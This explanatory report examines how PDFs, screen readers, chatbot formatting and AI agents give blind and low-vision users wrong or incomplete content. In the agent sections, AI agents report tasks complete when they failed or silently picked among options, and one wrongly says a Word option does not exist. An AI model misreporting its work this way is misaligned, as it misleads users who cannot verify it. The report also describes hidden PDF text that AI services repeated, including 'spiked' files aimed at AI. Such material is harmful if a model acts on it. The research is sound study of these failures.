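Most of these errors can occur without bad intent. A common source is a font without a usable ToUnicode table. Archives often store documents as PDF/A, a version of the format for long-term preservation. *Why PDF/A’s conformance level “b” fails machine reading* (Hendall, 2026) explains that the basic level guarantees only that a page will keep its appearance. A stricter level, marked "u", also requires a Unicode character for every glyph, but files at the two levels can look identical. Hendall considers wrong but plausible text the worst outcome, because the software reports no error.

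Some older Nepali fonts, such as Preeti, attach Nepali shapes to the codes for English letters. The page shows Nepali, but *Optimizing Nepali PDF Extraction* (2024) reports that software extracts Latin letters. A listener would notice this immediately. A single wrong entry in the table that maps a font's codes to characters is harder to catch. In *is the toUnicode CMap editable?* (2025), a question on Adobe's user forum, the writer found a font whose table listed a space for the code that drew a W. A screen reader that relied on this table would turn "Wage" into "age".

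A scanned document is only a picture until someone runs OCR on it. Without OCR, Acrobat tells the screen reader that the document appears to be empty and may need OCR, so the user at least knows there is a problem. OCR adds an invisible layer of text that people can search and listen to, but any recognition mistakes go into that layer too. If the decimal point in "1.5 mg" is faint, the software may read "15 mg". A sighted person still sees the correct dose in the scan, while a blind person hears one ten times too high. Deleting all invisible text would be a poor defence against deceptive files, because it would also remove the text that makes scans readable by screen readers.

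Automatic tagging also causes errors. When the LaTeX Project ran its untagged file through Acrobat Pro's automatic tagging, the Mac version separated a margin note from the paragraph beside it. The Windows version treated them as a single paragraph, so NVDA read them aloud in alternating lines. Both versions handled most ordinary text well, but neither made the mathematics intelligible.

Adobe now offers screen reader users this kind of repair when they open a file. *Enhanced screen reader capabilities with new cloud-based service* describes a tool that infers headings, tables, lists and column order, and recognises text in scans. Adobe says the results are more accurate but gives no error rate. Users have to send the document to Adobe, which says it does not store the file.

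### How common are these errors, and how many are deliberate?

People have hidden text in documents to influence search engines and, more recently, AI. The PDF Association mentions professors who use "spiked" PDFs to catch students who cheat with AI. If the hidden text is in the text layer, a blind student's screen reader may speak it as part of the assignment. Liu and Ming are more concerned about invoices, contracts and papers under review, where the person who supplies the file could gain if an AI system reads something different from what people see.

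To find out how often ordinary files contain the structures behind such mismatches, they scanned two collections of public PDFs.

| Kind of structure | 5,000 PDFs from the web | 4,722 academic papers |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced text | 0.46% | 0.02% |
| Text invisible on the page | 0.48% | 0.11% |
| Ambiguous reading order | 1.53% | 3.08% |
| Font-decoding problem | 0.24% | 6.81% |

These warnings are not confirmed errors, because the scanner looks for risky structures and doesn't check whether anyone would hear the wrong words. Most of its reading-order warnings come from ordinary columns and tables. Liu and Ming looked at 30 of the files flagged for font decoding and found no planted text. Most were academic papers made with TeX, the system underlying LaTeX, and their fonts lacked ToUnicode tables.

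Liu and Ming call these findings benign, which is right from a security point of view. But a blind researcher who opens a hundred such papers would find about seven in which software has to guess some of the characters. The scan also doesn't measure missing tags or recognition errors in scanned documents, so many more PDFs could read badly than the table suggests. Allyant, a company that sells PDF repair software, calls faulty character mapping one of the most common accessibility problems in PDFs, but gives no figures. None of this evidence shows how many real files people have altered to mislead readers.

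### Tests on PDF tools and AI services

Liu and Ming made a one-page test file for each of the 25 mismatches and ran the files through 16 PDF tools. Ten of these can both display a page and extract its text, so the researchers could compare the two results within the same program. Acrobat had the fewest mismatches, in 9 of the 25 files. PDFium, Chrome's PDF engine, had the most, in 22. PDF.js, which Firefox uses, had 15. All ten extracted text that was transparent or too small to see.

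The study shows that the underlying text can be wrong before it reaches a screen reader, but it did not test screen readers themselves. The researchers examined the text that Acrobat exports, which may differ from what it passes to NVDA or JAWS, and a browser processes text further before a screen reader speaks it. A blind person using Acrobat would therefore not necessarily hear 9 of the 25 errors.

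The second part of the study tested seven commercial AI services as they stood in March 2026. The researchers put each mismatch into a realistic one-page document and asked each service for a summary or a short answer. They counted a service as affected by a mismatch if it presented the false content as part of the document in at least one of ten tries. Most affected services did so in at least eight of the ten tries. This was true for 65 of the 69 affected combinations of mismatch and service in the summary test, and 96 of 100 in the question test.

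To rule out hallucinations, the team removed the mismatch from every document, left the visible text and the question unchanged, and ran 1,260 control tests. None produced the false content. The errors therefore came from the files, and the models were accurately repeating text that was not visible on the page.

The researchers ran the main tests through the interface that software developers use. They also tried each company's ordinary chat website, which is closer to what most BLV users would use.

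| Service | Mismatches through the developer interface, out of 25 | Mismatches on the chat website, out of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 21 | 19 |
| Grok 4.2 | 17 | 18 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 17 | 14 |
| Qwen (a different model on the website) | 17 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 19 |
| GLM-5.1 | 14 | 14 |
| Gemini 3 | 12 | 0 |

Gemini's score of zero suggests that its website was reading pictures of the pages instead of the stored text. The score stayed at zero when the researchers added filler to make the documents 40 and 80 pages long, but at 120 pages Gemini repeated the false content from 21 of the 25 files. It had apparently switched to the stored text, perhaps because reading hundreds of page images is expensive, and it did not notify the user.

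Companies have released newer models since March, so these results may no longer describe their services. But a better model won't necessarily fix the problem. Three Anthropic models of different abilities failed on the same 15 mismatches, which suggests that the cause was the software that prepares PDFs for them. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did slightly better than GPT-5.4, failing on 18 mismatches instead of 21, because it no longer picked up three kinds of invisible text. Running a model at home for privacy doesn't avoid the problem. Two popular programs for doing so, Ollama and LM Studio, passed on false content from 16 and 17 of the test files.

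### One file, three readers

A sighted person, a screen reader and an AI model can each get different content from the same file. The table lists what each is expected to get in five examples, based on Adobe's documentation and Liu and Ming's tests. No one has tested all the readers on the same files.

| Problem in the file | Sighted person | Screen reader | AI that reads stored text | AI that reads page images |
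|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActualText replaces "SAFE" with "FRAUD" | SAFE | FRAUD, in Acrobat | Either, depending on the software | SAFE |
| Transparent extra sentence | Does not see it | May speak it | Often includes it | Does not see it |
| Untagged dosage table, stored by column | Warfarin, 2 mg | May say "warfarin, 5 mg" | May answer 5 mg | Should answer 2 mg |
| R listed as A in the ToUnicode table | R | Probably A | Usually A | R |
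| Scan of "1.5 mg" with "15 mg" in its text layer | 1.5 mg | 15 mg | 15 mg | 1.5 mg, if legible |

Low-vision users may use a magnifier and speech together. The magnifier enlarges the page as drawn, while the speech comes from the text layer, so someone who follows the words by eye while listening may notice when the two differ. They can't make that comparison when they use speech alone for a long passage.

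Suppose a blind patient hears the warfarin dose read aloud as 5 mg, doubts it, and uploads the leaflet to a chatbot. If the chatbot reads the stored text, it may also answer 5 mg. The two answers would then agree only because both came from the same faulty text. Asking a second chatbot adds little if it reads the file the same way. A chatbot that reads the page as a picture should answer 2 mg, the dose shown on the page, and the patient can tell from the disagreement that something is wrong.

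Copying the passage from the PDF into a chatbot is no better, since the copied text also comes from the text layer. It may not even match what the user heard. *PDF/A-3u as an archival format for Accessible mathematics* reports that when formulas had both alt text and ActualText, Acrobat's accessible text used the alt text, while the clipboard received the ActualText.

The user can avoid the text layer by giving the AI a screenshot of the page instead of the PDF. The Convenient OCR feature in JAWS is a similar option, which APH recommends for PDFs that contain only images. AppleVis' *Apple previews new accessibility features coming later this year* (2026) reports that Apple's VoiceOver will be able to give detailed AI descriptions of text and images.

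When AI reads a document from a picture, it can make the same errors it makes with photographs. A screenshot is sharper than a photo of a tin, but a model can still misread a digit or lose its place in a large table. If the screen reader gives one dose and the AI gives another, the user knows to check but not which is right. A sighted person can confirm what the page shows. The document's author is less likely to find the fault, because proofreading the page won't reveal it and they would have to listen to the file or read the extracted text.

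An AI model can also introduce new errors while it repairs old ones. The LaTeX Project gave its untagged PDF to two older versions of ChatGPT and asked for an accessible version for a blind reader. The results were much easier to listen to than the original, but the earlier model left out an important footnote and margin note and put a table's headings over the wrong columns. In one attempt, the later model rewrote and shortened much of the text and changed the meaning of a list item. More careful prompts reduced the rewriting, but material still went missing. The team called the combination of fluent reading and corrupted information "dangerous". A person who hears the matrix as "thirteen twenty four" has some reason to suspect the file, but is less likely to notice errors in text that reads smoothly.

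Text extraction that gets every character right still leaves out part of what a sighted reader sees. In *What the Author Wrote, What the Agent Reads* (2026), plain text extraction from PDFs recovered none of 126 formatting cues, such as highlighting and strikethrough.

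## What do AI answers and summaries lose when they are heard?

A chatbot can write a correct answer that a screen reader then reads aloud wrongly. For example, a listener may hear 10⁵ (one hundred thousand) as "105". Errors like this come from how the website and the screen reader handle the text, so a more accurate AI model won't prevent them. What the listener hears also depends on which screen reader they use and its settings.

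### Superscripts and minus signs

Web pages use a superscript tag to raise the 5 in 10⁵. Screen readers treat the tag as formatting, and many leave formatting out unless the user asks for it. Cohn (2022) explained on WebAIM's mailing list that users generally want as clean a reading as possible. Cohn gave the example of a price with the cents in small raised digits. A screen reader may read $9⁹⁹ as nine hundred and ninety-nine dollars.

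*Brief Note on Super- and Subscript Text* (Roselli, 2022) tested the superscript tag in the main desktop screen readers. NVDA announced superscripts once the user turned on a setting. JAWS ignored them, although a reader of the article pointed to a hard-to-find option in its sound schemes. VoiceOver spoke them only if it also announced typefaces and font sizes, which Roselli considered impractical. Apple may have improved this since. *Superscripts and subscripts can finally be spoken by VoiceOver!* (TheBlindGuy07, 2026) reports that VoiceOver spoke them in a pre-release version of macOS 26.3.

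Sometimes the tag is missing, for instance because a program copied only the plain characters. A11y Testbed's *Subscript and superscript (subsup)*, a test page for accessibility checkers, contains ten squared without the tag, so it appears as 102. Neither of the two automated checkers on the page detected the error. Software can't easily flag it because 102 is also a valid number.

Exponents are safer written with a caret. Eleven Ways' *How screen readers read special characters* (2023) tested JAWS, NVDA and VoiceOver at their default settings, and all three read the caret aloud. A user who asks a chatbot to write 10^5 should therefore hear "ten caret five", which is clumsy but hard to mistake for 105.

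Screen readers can also skip minus signs. In *Ensuring negative numbers are available for everyone*, Katherman and Fairchild (2023) tested several ways of writing a negative amount with eight combinations of screen reader and browser, using default settings and moving through the page a line or an item at a time. The table gives some of their results.

| On the screen | NVDA | JAWS | VoiceOver on a Mac | TalkBack on Android |
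|---|---|---|---|---|
| -$100, with a keyboard hyphen | "minus 100 dollars" | "minus dollar 100" | "100 dollars" | "minus dollar 100" |
| - $100, with a hyphen and a space | "100 dollars" | "100 dollars" | "100 dollars" | "minus 100 dollars" |
| −$100, with a true minus sign | "minus 100 dollars" | "minus 100 dollars" | "minus 100 dollars" | "minus 100 dollars" |
| ($100), as accountants write it | "100 dollars" | "left paren dollar 100 right paren" | "100 dollars" | "dollar 100" |

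Seven of the eight combinations read a debt as a credit when its minus sign was typed as a hyphen followed by a space. Screen readers usually skip a hyphen between words because it is ordinary punctuation, and the space probably makes them treat this hyphen the same way. The true minus sign, a separate character that most keyboards lack, was read correctly everywhere except in Narrator, the screen reader built into Windows.

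Sighted readers barely notice how a chatbot writes negative amounts when it summarises a bank statement. If a screen reader skips the minus sign, a blind user can find it by moving through the amount one character at a time, but has little reason to do so after hearing "100 dollars".

### Formulas

AI models usually write mathematics in LaTeX code, which the chat website should turn into a formula. If it doesn't, the user hears the code. For example, the Greek letter alpha with a subscript 1 is \alpha_1 in LaTeX. Going by Eleven Ways' tests of the individual symbols, JAWS would read this as "backslash alpha underline 1". NVDA would skip the backslash and underscore and read "alpha 1", which is easier to listen to, but the user can't tell that the 1 is a subscript.

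The best solution is MathML, a web standard that labels each part of a formula, such as a number, operator or superscript. HTMHell's *A11y Considerations in Math on the Web* (2025) shows that these labels reach the accessibility tree, and that VoiceOver and JAWS handle them well. NVDA needed an add-on until NV Access built one into *NVDA 2026.1*. Users can now choose whether NVDA reads ½ as "1 slash 2", "1 divided by 2" or "one half", according to NV Access' *NVDA 2026.1.1 User Guide*.

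Many websites use two copies of each formula. The developer hides the visual copy from screen readers with an attribute called aria-hidden, and the screen reader reads the other copy, which is written in MathML. Both copies have to be set up correctly. In *Math Equations*, a post on the user forum of the teaching platform Canvas, a course author reported that the screen reader NVDA read each formula twice. It read one half x first as "12 x" and then correctly.

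Screen readers seem to skip parts of formulas in Google's Gemini, according to users. In the mailing-list post *Reading Math on Gemini*, Fahim (2026) describes studying mathematics with the screen reader NVDA when it began to skip numbers and symbols. Another member of the list found that Gemini's website had marked them aria-hidden, which hides them from screen readers. If the page has no MathML copy of the formula to read instead, the screen reader skips them without announcing that anything is missing.

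A Gemini user heard "v sub w when is a center word" and worked out from an extra space in the text that a "w" was missing after "when". In a reply to that user, *Math Not Accessible In Gemini*, Lacy's (2026) remedy was to tell Gemini to remember that the reader uses a screen reader and needs plain text, but the instruction had to be repeated separately for chemistry. The problem persisted in April, when Yong Shing (2026) wrote in *Problem with reading Math formula or equation* that Gemini went back to its usual format after several replies. NVDA's mathematics add-on did not help, presumably because it never received the formulas.

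These reports come from a handful of users, one of whom had no such trouble with ChatGPT. But they agree on the cause, and the error is hard to notice. Although a missing variable often breaks the grammar of a sentence, an equation missing a factor of 2 may still sound complete.

### Look-alike letters and foreign words

Unicode includes many characters that look like ordinary letters but have different code numbers. Some are decorative, such as white capitals in black squares, and a chatbot may use them when someone asks for an eye-catching social media post. A sighted person reads them as normal words. According to a code change to the screen reader NVDA, shown on SemanticDiff, a listener heard either the full Unicode name of each letter or nothing.

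NVDA now converts these characters to plain letters, but only if the user turns on Unicode normalization, which replaces variant characters with standard ones. The setting can also remove a character the user needs. Laasala (2026), in *Acute accent lost from speech output*, found that it replaced a standalone accent with a space.

Other look-alikes come from different alphabets. The Cyrillic letter "а" looks the same as the Latin "a", but speech software may mispronounce a word that contains it or break the word up. Under failure F71 in WCAG's supporting documents, a page that uses look-alike characters in place of real text, without a text alternative, fails success criterion 1.1.1 (Level A). The rule applies whether a person or a model wrote the text.

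Screen readers can mispronounce foreign words even when they are spelled correctly. The Spanish word for eleven is "once", and an English voice will read it as the English word "once". To prevent this, the website has to label the word as Spanish in its code, and the screen reader has to switch to a Spanish voice. NV Access' *NVDA 2025.3.2 User Guide* lists settings for switching language and dialect automatically. But in Eleven Ways' test, VoiceOver did not switch voices for a table cell that the testers had labelled as Spanish.

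At Level AA, WCAG requires labels that mark changes of language. Google (2025) states in its accessibility report on Gemini that the product meets this requirement. Google's auditors worked through 31 features, but they could check only a sample of Gemini's possible answers because it writes new text for every user. Someone learning Spanish can test the labels by asking Gemini for a sentence in English and Spanish and listening for the screen reader to change voice.

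### Lists, tables and long replies

A chatbot often formats its answers with headings, lists and tables. It usually marks this formatting with symbols, such as asterisks around bold words and vertical bars between table columns, which the website converts into web elements. All three screen readers in Eleven Ways' test read an asterisk as "star", so if the conversion fails, a bold word may begin with "star star".

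Unconverted tables are worse. JAWS spoke the vertical bars between columns, but NVDA skipped them, so it might read a row of a medicine table as "Warfarin 2 1". Even a properly converted table needs marked headers, so that a listener moving to a cell can hear "morning" or "evening" instead of hearing only a number and having to remember which column it belongs to.

Some answers only look structured. Disability World, in a guide to writing AI prompts for screen reader users, points out that screen readers don't recognize typed bullet characters as a list, so the user doesn't hear how many items there are and can't jump from one to the next. Bold lines used as headings cause the same trouble.

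These faults waste more of the listener's time when an answer is long. Disability World estimates that a 600-word answer takes four minutes to hear, which matches ordinary speaking speed. Many experienced users listen much faster, but they still need headings to get to the part they want.

### Finding the answer on the page

When a chatbot finishes writing, a screen reader user may hear nothing, because the screen reader's position on the page hasn't changed. The website has to mark the answer as an area whose updates the screen reader should announce. Users can also turn these announcements off. The screen reader NVDA has a keyboard command for this, so someone who presses it by accident could miss answers from a chatbot that works properly.

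*A Preliminary Evaluation of Generative AI Tools for Blind Users* (Leporini, Buzzi and Della Penna, 2025) compared four chatbots. Three blind experts, each with more than 20 years of screen reader experience, used them with JAWS on Windows, and two sighted experts examined the code. They wrote a prompt, read the answer, asked a follow-up question and copied one answer for use elsewhere.

| Chatbot | While it is writing | When the answer is ready | Moving between answers |
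|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | "ChatGPT is generating a response" | JAWS reads the answer automatically | Headings such as "ChatGPT said" |
| Copilot | Silence | JAWS reads the answer automatically | Headings such as "Copilot said" |
| Gemini | "Gemini is typing" | "Gemini has responded", and the user has to find the answer | Each question is a heading |
| Perplexity | "Pending", but not always | No automatic reading | No headings, so users search for the word "Response" |

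All four were usable, but each took many keystrokes to go back to an answer. This makes answers harder to check, because someone who hears a surprising number read out automatically has to find the answer again before they can go through the number character by character. The copy buttons did not indicate which answer they would copy, and Gemini's was inside a menu.

Perplexity surrounded its answers with source links, which users had to move past to reach the text. To check a claim, a listener has to work out which link belongs to which sentence, open it, find the passage by ear, and then return to their place in the answer. A sighted user can often match a sentence to its source by looking at the number beside it.

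Leporini and colleagues also ran Lighthouse, an automated accessibility checker, which scored all four websites above 90%. Those scores didn't reflect most of what slowed the blind experts down. The team describes its results as exploratory, since a test with five experts can't establish how often ordinary users run into the obstacles it finds.

The companies have fixed some faults and left or introduced others. ChatGPT's copy button had no label when Adnin and Das did their interviews, but it had one by the 2025 evaluation. In July 2026, *Serious accessibility regressions in ChatGPT with VoiceOver and NVDA* reported that its author had lost access to major features of a paid account, which sighted people could apparently still select with a mouse. The post asks about Deep Research, which produces long reports, and Agent Mode. This is one person's account, but it shows why a good result in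 one test may not last.

Google's December 2025 audit of Gemini found that screen reader users might not learn about new or changed content in about 20 of the 31 features, including a new chat. Yet Leporini and colleagues had heard JAWS announce "Gemini has responded". Google used NVDA, so either the two screen readers handle the website differently or the website changed between the tests. Google also found buttons with the same label that did different things, including some on the page for editing and regenerating an answer.

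Low-vision users can also lose parts of an answer. Google's audit found that enlarging the page to 200% cut off or covered some content in Deep Research reports. Users who don't know that content is missing have no reason to zoom out and look for it.

### Formatting that never reaches the model

When someone uploads a file and asks for a summary, the software that extracts its text often discards colour, highlighting and crossed-out lines before the model begins. Suppose a lease contains two sentences about repairs:

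~~The tenant pays for all repairs.~~ The landlord pays for all repairs.

When a lease has one rule crossed out and a new one after it, a sighted tenant sees the line and ignores the old rule. Plain text extraction keeps both rules but drops the line. The model then has two contradictory rules, and it may report the old one or combine them into a rule that isn't in the lease.

The tenant's screen reader might not reveal the mistake. NVDA can report strikethrough, but if that setting is off, the listener hears two sentences that sound equally valid. PDFs can be worse, because the strikethrough may be only a line drawn across the letters, with nothing in the text layer to indicate it.

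The words usually survive even when their formatting is lost. In the PDF test from *What the Author Wrote, What the Agent Reads*, plain extraction lost all 126 formatting cues but kept the words marked by 107 of them, including 21 of the 27 struck-out passages. The text looks complete, so nothing warns the model or the user that formatting is missing.

Better conversion software solves much of this problem. Another PDF tool in the same test recovered the strikethrough in 19 of the 27 passages. A model that receives a picture of the page may also detect the strikethrough.

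Word files have a similar problem with tracked changes, which record edits to a document. The study examined 28 tracked changes, and conversion to plain text lost the value in question entirely in 16 of them. In three others it kept only the old value, so a model would have given an outdated figure as current.

The researchers scanned 6,462 policy documents and found struck-out text in 35 and tracked changes in 40. Colour was far more common. About a third of the documents contained deliberate red text or highlighting, and 10.3% had it on a sentence that stated an obligation.

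To measure the effect, the researchers asked AI models to list the requirements that each document's author had emphasized. They scored the lists from 0 to 1, with credit for finding the emphasized requirements and a penalty for adding others. The main model scored 0.69 when the text included labels for the formatting and 0.075 with plain text. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI scored no higher with plain text.

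Removing only the strikethrough made no measurable difference to these scores. This is weak evidence about the lease, because the task was to find emphasised requirements, not to decide which of two clauses was still in force. The tracked changes are more like the lease case, but there were only 28 of them.

### What a summary leaves out

Omissions are harder for a listener to catch than invented claims, because the listener hears an invented claim and may find it odd or search the document for it. Suppose a summary covers six of a lease's 40 clauses. The listener can check for inventions by looking up six claims, but to check for omissions they have to go through the other 34 clauses, which is the work the summary was meant to save.

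The summary should leave out most of those 34 clauses, but the model has to predict which ones matter to this tenant. For example, a clause about pets that is unimportant to most people is decisive for someone with a guide dog.

Sighted people can have the same problem, but they often see the document before or beside the summary. A red box or a sum of money in bold can catch their attention even if they aren't looking for it. Screen reader users can skim too, mainly by jumping between headings, but a summary often replaces that step, so they may hear only the points the model selected. A follow-up question helps if the tenant already suspects that the lease mentions dogs.

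Omissions are also harder to count than invented details, because someone has to decide what the summary should have included. *What the Author Wrote, What the Agent Reads* uses the red text and highlighting added by each document's author as the standard. In a further test, an AI system condensed 68 documents into sets of reference notes. The notes contained the text of 66.5% of the marked requirements with the paper's best conversion method, and 60.7% with docling, a widely used converter.

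So by this count, at least a third of the passages that authors had deliberately emphasised were missing from the notes. The true loss may be smaller, because the count relied on matching words and could have treated rephrased requirements as missing. The notes were also written for other AI systems to use, and a one-paragraph summary for a person would have to leave out much more.

Screen readers now include features that answer questions about a page. Google's *New AI and accessibility updates across Android, Chrome and more* describes how TalkBack users can ask Gemini about their whole screen, for example what a product in a shopping app is made of. The hallucination rate in Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues' diary study probably doesn't carry over to TalkBack, because the app in that study used an older model and worked from photos instead of a sharp screen. The rate also doesn't include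 omissions, only false statements.

The screen may also show only part of a page. A screen reader moves through the whole page, including the parts below the visible area, so its user may not know where the screen ends. If Gemini receives only what is on display, it could correctly find no return fee there even though the fee appears further down the page.

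## What goes wrong when an AI agent acts for a blind user?

A model that misreads a label gives the user a false belief, but an AI agent can also get an action wrong. It may put the wrong item in a shopping basket, leave a file unsaved or alter a setting, and then report that it has finished. A blind user who doubts the report has to search the website or document to find out what happened, which is much of the work the agent was meant to spare them.

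### How an agent works

Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Are We There Yet?*, describe a Windows agent called OLLA that they built for blind users. It follows the same basic loop as commercial agents. When the user types a request, such as changing a document's margins, OLLA goes through these steps:

1. It takes a screenshot and copies the accessibility tree of the open application.
2. It sends both to an AI model, along with the request and a record of recent steps.
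3. The model returns one action, such as clicking a particular button, with the button's name, role and position.
4. OLLA carries out the action through Windows' accessibility interface, plays a sound or message, and starts again with a new screenshot and tree.
5. When the model judges that the task is complete, it returns "done", and OLLA tells the user.

When the model marks a task complete, the loop ends and the user hears that it is complete, even if it isn't.

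Some agents use only screenshots and others only the page's structure. A screenshot shows what a sighted person would see, but the model has to work out exactly where to click. The accessibility tree, a compact version of the page's structure, names each control. In an example from *Building Browser Agents* (2025), a form field for a total weight in kilograms takes over 100 lines of page code but only a few lines in the tree. But the tree is only as good as the labels the website's developers wrote, so many agents combine it with a screenshot.

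### Interfaces that assume someone is watching

A sighted user can watch an agent move the pointer and stop it when it opens the wrong page. OpenAI's Operator, an agent from early 2025, ran a browser on the company's computers and streamed pictures of it to the user, with short text updates. A screen reader can't navigate a web page inside a picture, so a blind user could read the updates but had no independent way to inspect the page.

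OpenAI's Atlas, a browser with a built-in ChatGPT agent, came out in October 2025. The software developer Simon Willison wrote on his weblog that its main defence seemed to be "expecting the user to carefully watch" everything the agent did. Blind users had trouble even starting it. Taylor Arndt, an accessibility specialist interviewed for Double Tap's *ChatGPT Atlas Accessibility*, gave it one out of ten for screen reader access, citing unlabelled buttons and an inaccessible setup. In *Revised... The new web broswer, Chat GPT Atlas, has onboarding issues*, Oliver (2025) also struggled with the setup but found the browser itself more usable than he had first thought.

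A user may also be unsure whether an agent is running at all. *Serious accessibility regressions in ChatGPT with VoiceOver and NVDA* reports that its author typed the command for ChatGPT's agent into the message box, but couldn't tell whether ChatGPT had switched on the agent or was only replying to the wording.

### Tasks reported complete

For *Morae*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) asked four blind and low-vision people who had never used an agent to use one on everyday websites for a week. The agent was a modified version of TaxyAI, an open-source browser extension that ran on GPT-4 by default. The modified version had an added instruction to stop before risky steps such as paying for an order.

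The participants made 576 requests that the websites could fulfil, and the agent reported that it had completed 484 of them. Two researchers then compared those reports with the screenshots and logs.

| What had happened | Tasks | Share of the 484 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent had done the task correctly | 189 | 39% |
| The agent had made a clear mistake | 113 | 23% |
| The request left out something the website needed | 107 | 22% |
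| Several options fitted the request, and the agent picked one | 75 | 15% |

The agent's clear mistakes included adding the "cheapest" item to the basket without sorting the products by price. Incomplete requests were often for flights. A participant would name two airports but no date or ticket type, and the agent would leave those fields blank or keep the website's defaults.

One participant asked for the cheapest sweetened sparkling water on the website of Target, an American retailer. The agent searched for the product, sorted the results by price and added the first one to the basket. Three drinks shared the lowest price but had different flavours and customer ratings. The agent said only that the task was complete and didn't mention the other two drinks, which a sighted shopper could have seen in the results.

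The researchers counted this as an inaccurate completion, along with every other task in which the agent made a choice for the user. By that count, 61% of the completion reports were wrong. The standard is strict, since the shopper might have been happy with any of the three drinks and some travellers do want the default ticket. If only the 113 clear mistakes are counted, the figure is 23%. A more accurate agent would make fewer of those mistakes, but it would still have no information about which flavour someone likes.

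Follow-up interviews showed that in 95% of the cases with a hidden choice, participants had not realised there were other options. One said, "Without this interview I wouldn't know there were several choices". The researchers discussed only twelve such tasks, three with each of the four participants. No whole number of tasks out of twelve comes to 95%, so they may have counted individual choices instead. The study also had no sighted comparison group, and sighted people who leave an agent to work by itself will miss options too.

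### When should an agent stop and ask?

An agent that asks about everything saves its user little effort. Peng and colleagues built Morae, a new version of the TaxyAI agent, to pause only when a choice depends on the user's preferences. At each step, it classifies its planned actions as critical or non-critical. An action is critical if it involves a preference or reveals information the agent needs to tell whether there is a choice. In the sparkling water example, sorting by price is critical because the tie only becomes clear afterwards.

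The model then writes questions for itself, such as whether several products fit the request, and answers them from the page, the request and its record of earlier steps. If any answer is yes, the ambiguity indicator A is 1. Otherwise it is 0. A second indicator, I, is 1 if the agent has recorded enough detail for the user to make an informed choice. Once the critical actions are complete, the two values determine what Morae does next:

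| A | I | Next step | In the sparkling water example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 or 1 | Carry on | Only one drink has the lowest price |
| 1 | 0 | Collect more details | Three drinks tie, but the agent hasn't recorded their flavours |
| 1 | 1 | Pause and ask | The agent has the flavours and ratings of all three |

When Morae pauses, it plays a distinctive tone and creates a small form with labelled headings and controls, such as radio buttons for the three drinks. The user can choose one or type an answer. For a flight, the form lists the missing details and shows the defaults that will apply unless the user changes them.

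The researchers tested Morae on 256 tasks from the field study, half of which required a pause, and ran each task three times. To succeed, an agent had to stop at exactly the right step in tasks that required a pause and finish the others without stopping.

| Agent | Pause needed | No pause needed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaxyAI with an instruction to pause when unsure | 18.0% | 33.1% | 25.5% |
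| OpenAI Operator | 50.8% | 55.5% | 53.1% |
| Morae | 65.6% | 44.8% | 55.2% |

Simply telling the agent to pause when a preference was unclear worked badly. Morae was much better than Operator at stopping for a choice, but worse at completing tasks that involved no choice. Its small overall lead depends on the even split between the two kinds of task, because Morae leads only if more than about 42% of tasks require a pause. In the field study, 38% of the tasks that the agent reported complete involved an unspecified choice. At that rate, Operator would lead by about one percentage point.

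Overall success may be the wrong measure for a blind shopper, though, because a choice the agent makes silently is harder to notice than an unnecessary question. Morae still missed about 30% of the necessary pauses, and about 40% of the pauses it made were unnecessary or too early.

Ten other blind and low-vision people then tried nine tasks with each of three agents, on Target, Google Calendar and Google Docs. They completed an average of 5.5 tasks with Morae, 3.9 with Operator and 2.6 with TaxyAI. With Morae, they also made more choices that matched their preferences. Tasks took longer with Morae, at an average of 129 seconds, compared with 87 for Operator and 56 for TaxyAI. All ten preferred Morae, although one was comfortable with less supervision and wanted to set how often it paused.

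Part of Morae's advantage came from letting people check the result. It worked in users' own browsers, so they could check the page with their screen readers afterwards. It could also use a second AI model to inspect the screen. One participant said of Operator, "I often felt uncertain about whether my requested changes took effect".

### Three weeks of everyday tasks

In a diary study by Kodandaram and colleagues, eight blind people used OLLA on their own Windows computers for three weeks. They issued 1,258 commands in 12 applications, including Word, Excel, Outlook and Zoom. OLLA ran on GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025. Four annotators did the tasks themselves and then judged how far OLLA had got.

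GPT-5 completed 52.5% of the tasks and partly completed another 34.3%. On the remaining 13.2%, it made no valid progress or produced the wrong result. It was most reliable on simple commands with an obvious control, such as changing a font or inserting a page break. Its success rate ranged from 65% in Calculator to 35% in OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program, with Excel at 44%.

In the partly completed tasks, the agent completed an average of 68% of the necessary steps before it went wrong. The user may then have to find out which steps it took and undo some of them before starting again.

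The annotators could assign several causes to one failure, so the shares below overlap.

| What went wrong | How often with GPT-5 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The action didn't match the screen | 24.6% of unsuccessful tasks | The agent gives a tab the wrong type of control, or looks for a command under the wrong tab |
| The agent missed a control behind a menu or dialog | 21.4% of unsuccessful tasks | Asked for a 15-by-15 table, it stops at the largest size on the visible grid |
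| It used a procedure from another program | 17.1% of unsuccessful tasks | It follows the steps for Word in OneNote |
| It chose a common setting instead of the requested one | 11.4% of unsuccessful tasks | It sets "Normal" margins when the user asked for specific measurements |
| It lost track of what had been on screen earlier | 10.2% of unsuccessful tasks | After creating an Excel sheet, it can't return to the previous one |
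| It failed to coordinate two programs | 7.4% of unsuccessful tasks | It copies a chart in Excel but doesn't paste it into Word |
| It dropped part of the request | 20.6% of partly completed tasks | It changes the font to Arial but doesn't change the size to 14 |
| It stopped too early or didn't stop | 17.6% of partly completed tasks | It keeps adding new sheets to an Excel workbook |

Some of these errors are easy to find by ear. A screen reader user who moves through the workbook will come across the extra sheets, but may not hear that the font size is wrong, just as users often don't hear superscripts.

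The agent could also give false information about what a program can do. When one user asked for custom margins in Word, the agent reported that there was no matching option. The option exists, but it is in a separate dialog that opens from the Margins menu, and the agent hadn't found it. Such an error can persuade someone to give up on a task they could have done themselves. But the user can't assume the agent is wrong, because some requests are impossible. In the Morae field study, 28 requests were for things the website couldn't do, such as booking a hotel through Target.

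In another case, the user asked OLLA to save a Word file as a PDF. The agent correctly opened the export menu and selected PDF but never pressed the final Save button, so it didn't create the PDF.

The 52.5% success rate applies only to the tasks that participants chose to try. Some kept the agent away from banking, passwords and personal documents, and some stopped trying a type of task after it had failed several times. As a result, the study has little evidence about the tasks where an error would do the most harm, and giving up on difficult tasks probably raised the success rate. The study also left out low-vision users and web applications.

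The researchers later ran the same commands through four other models. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 48.5%, close enough to GPT-5 that the difference could be due to chance. The other three scored between 38% and 44%. All five models made the same kinds of mistakes, so the failures were not unique to GPT-5.

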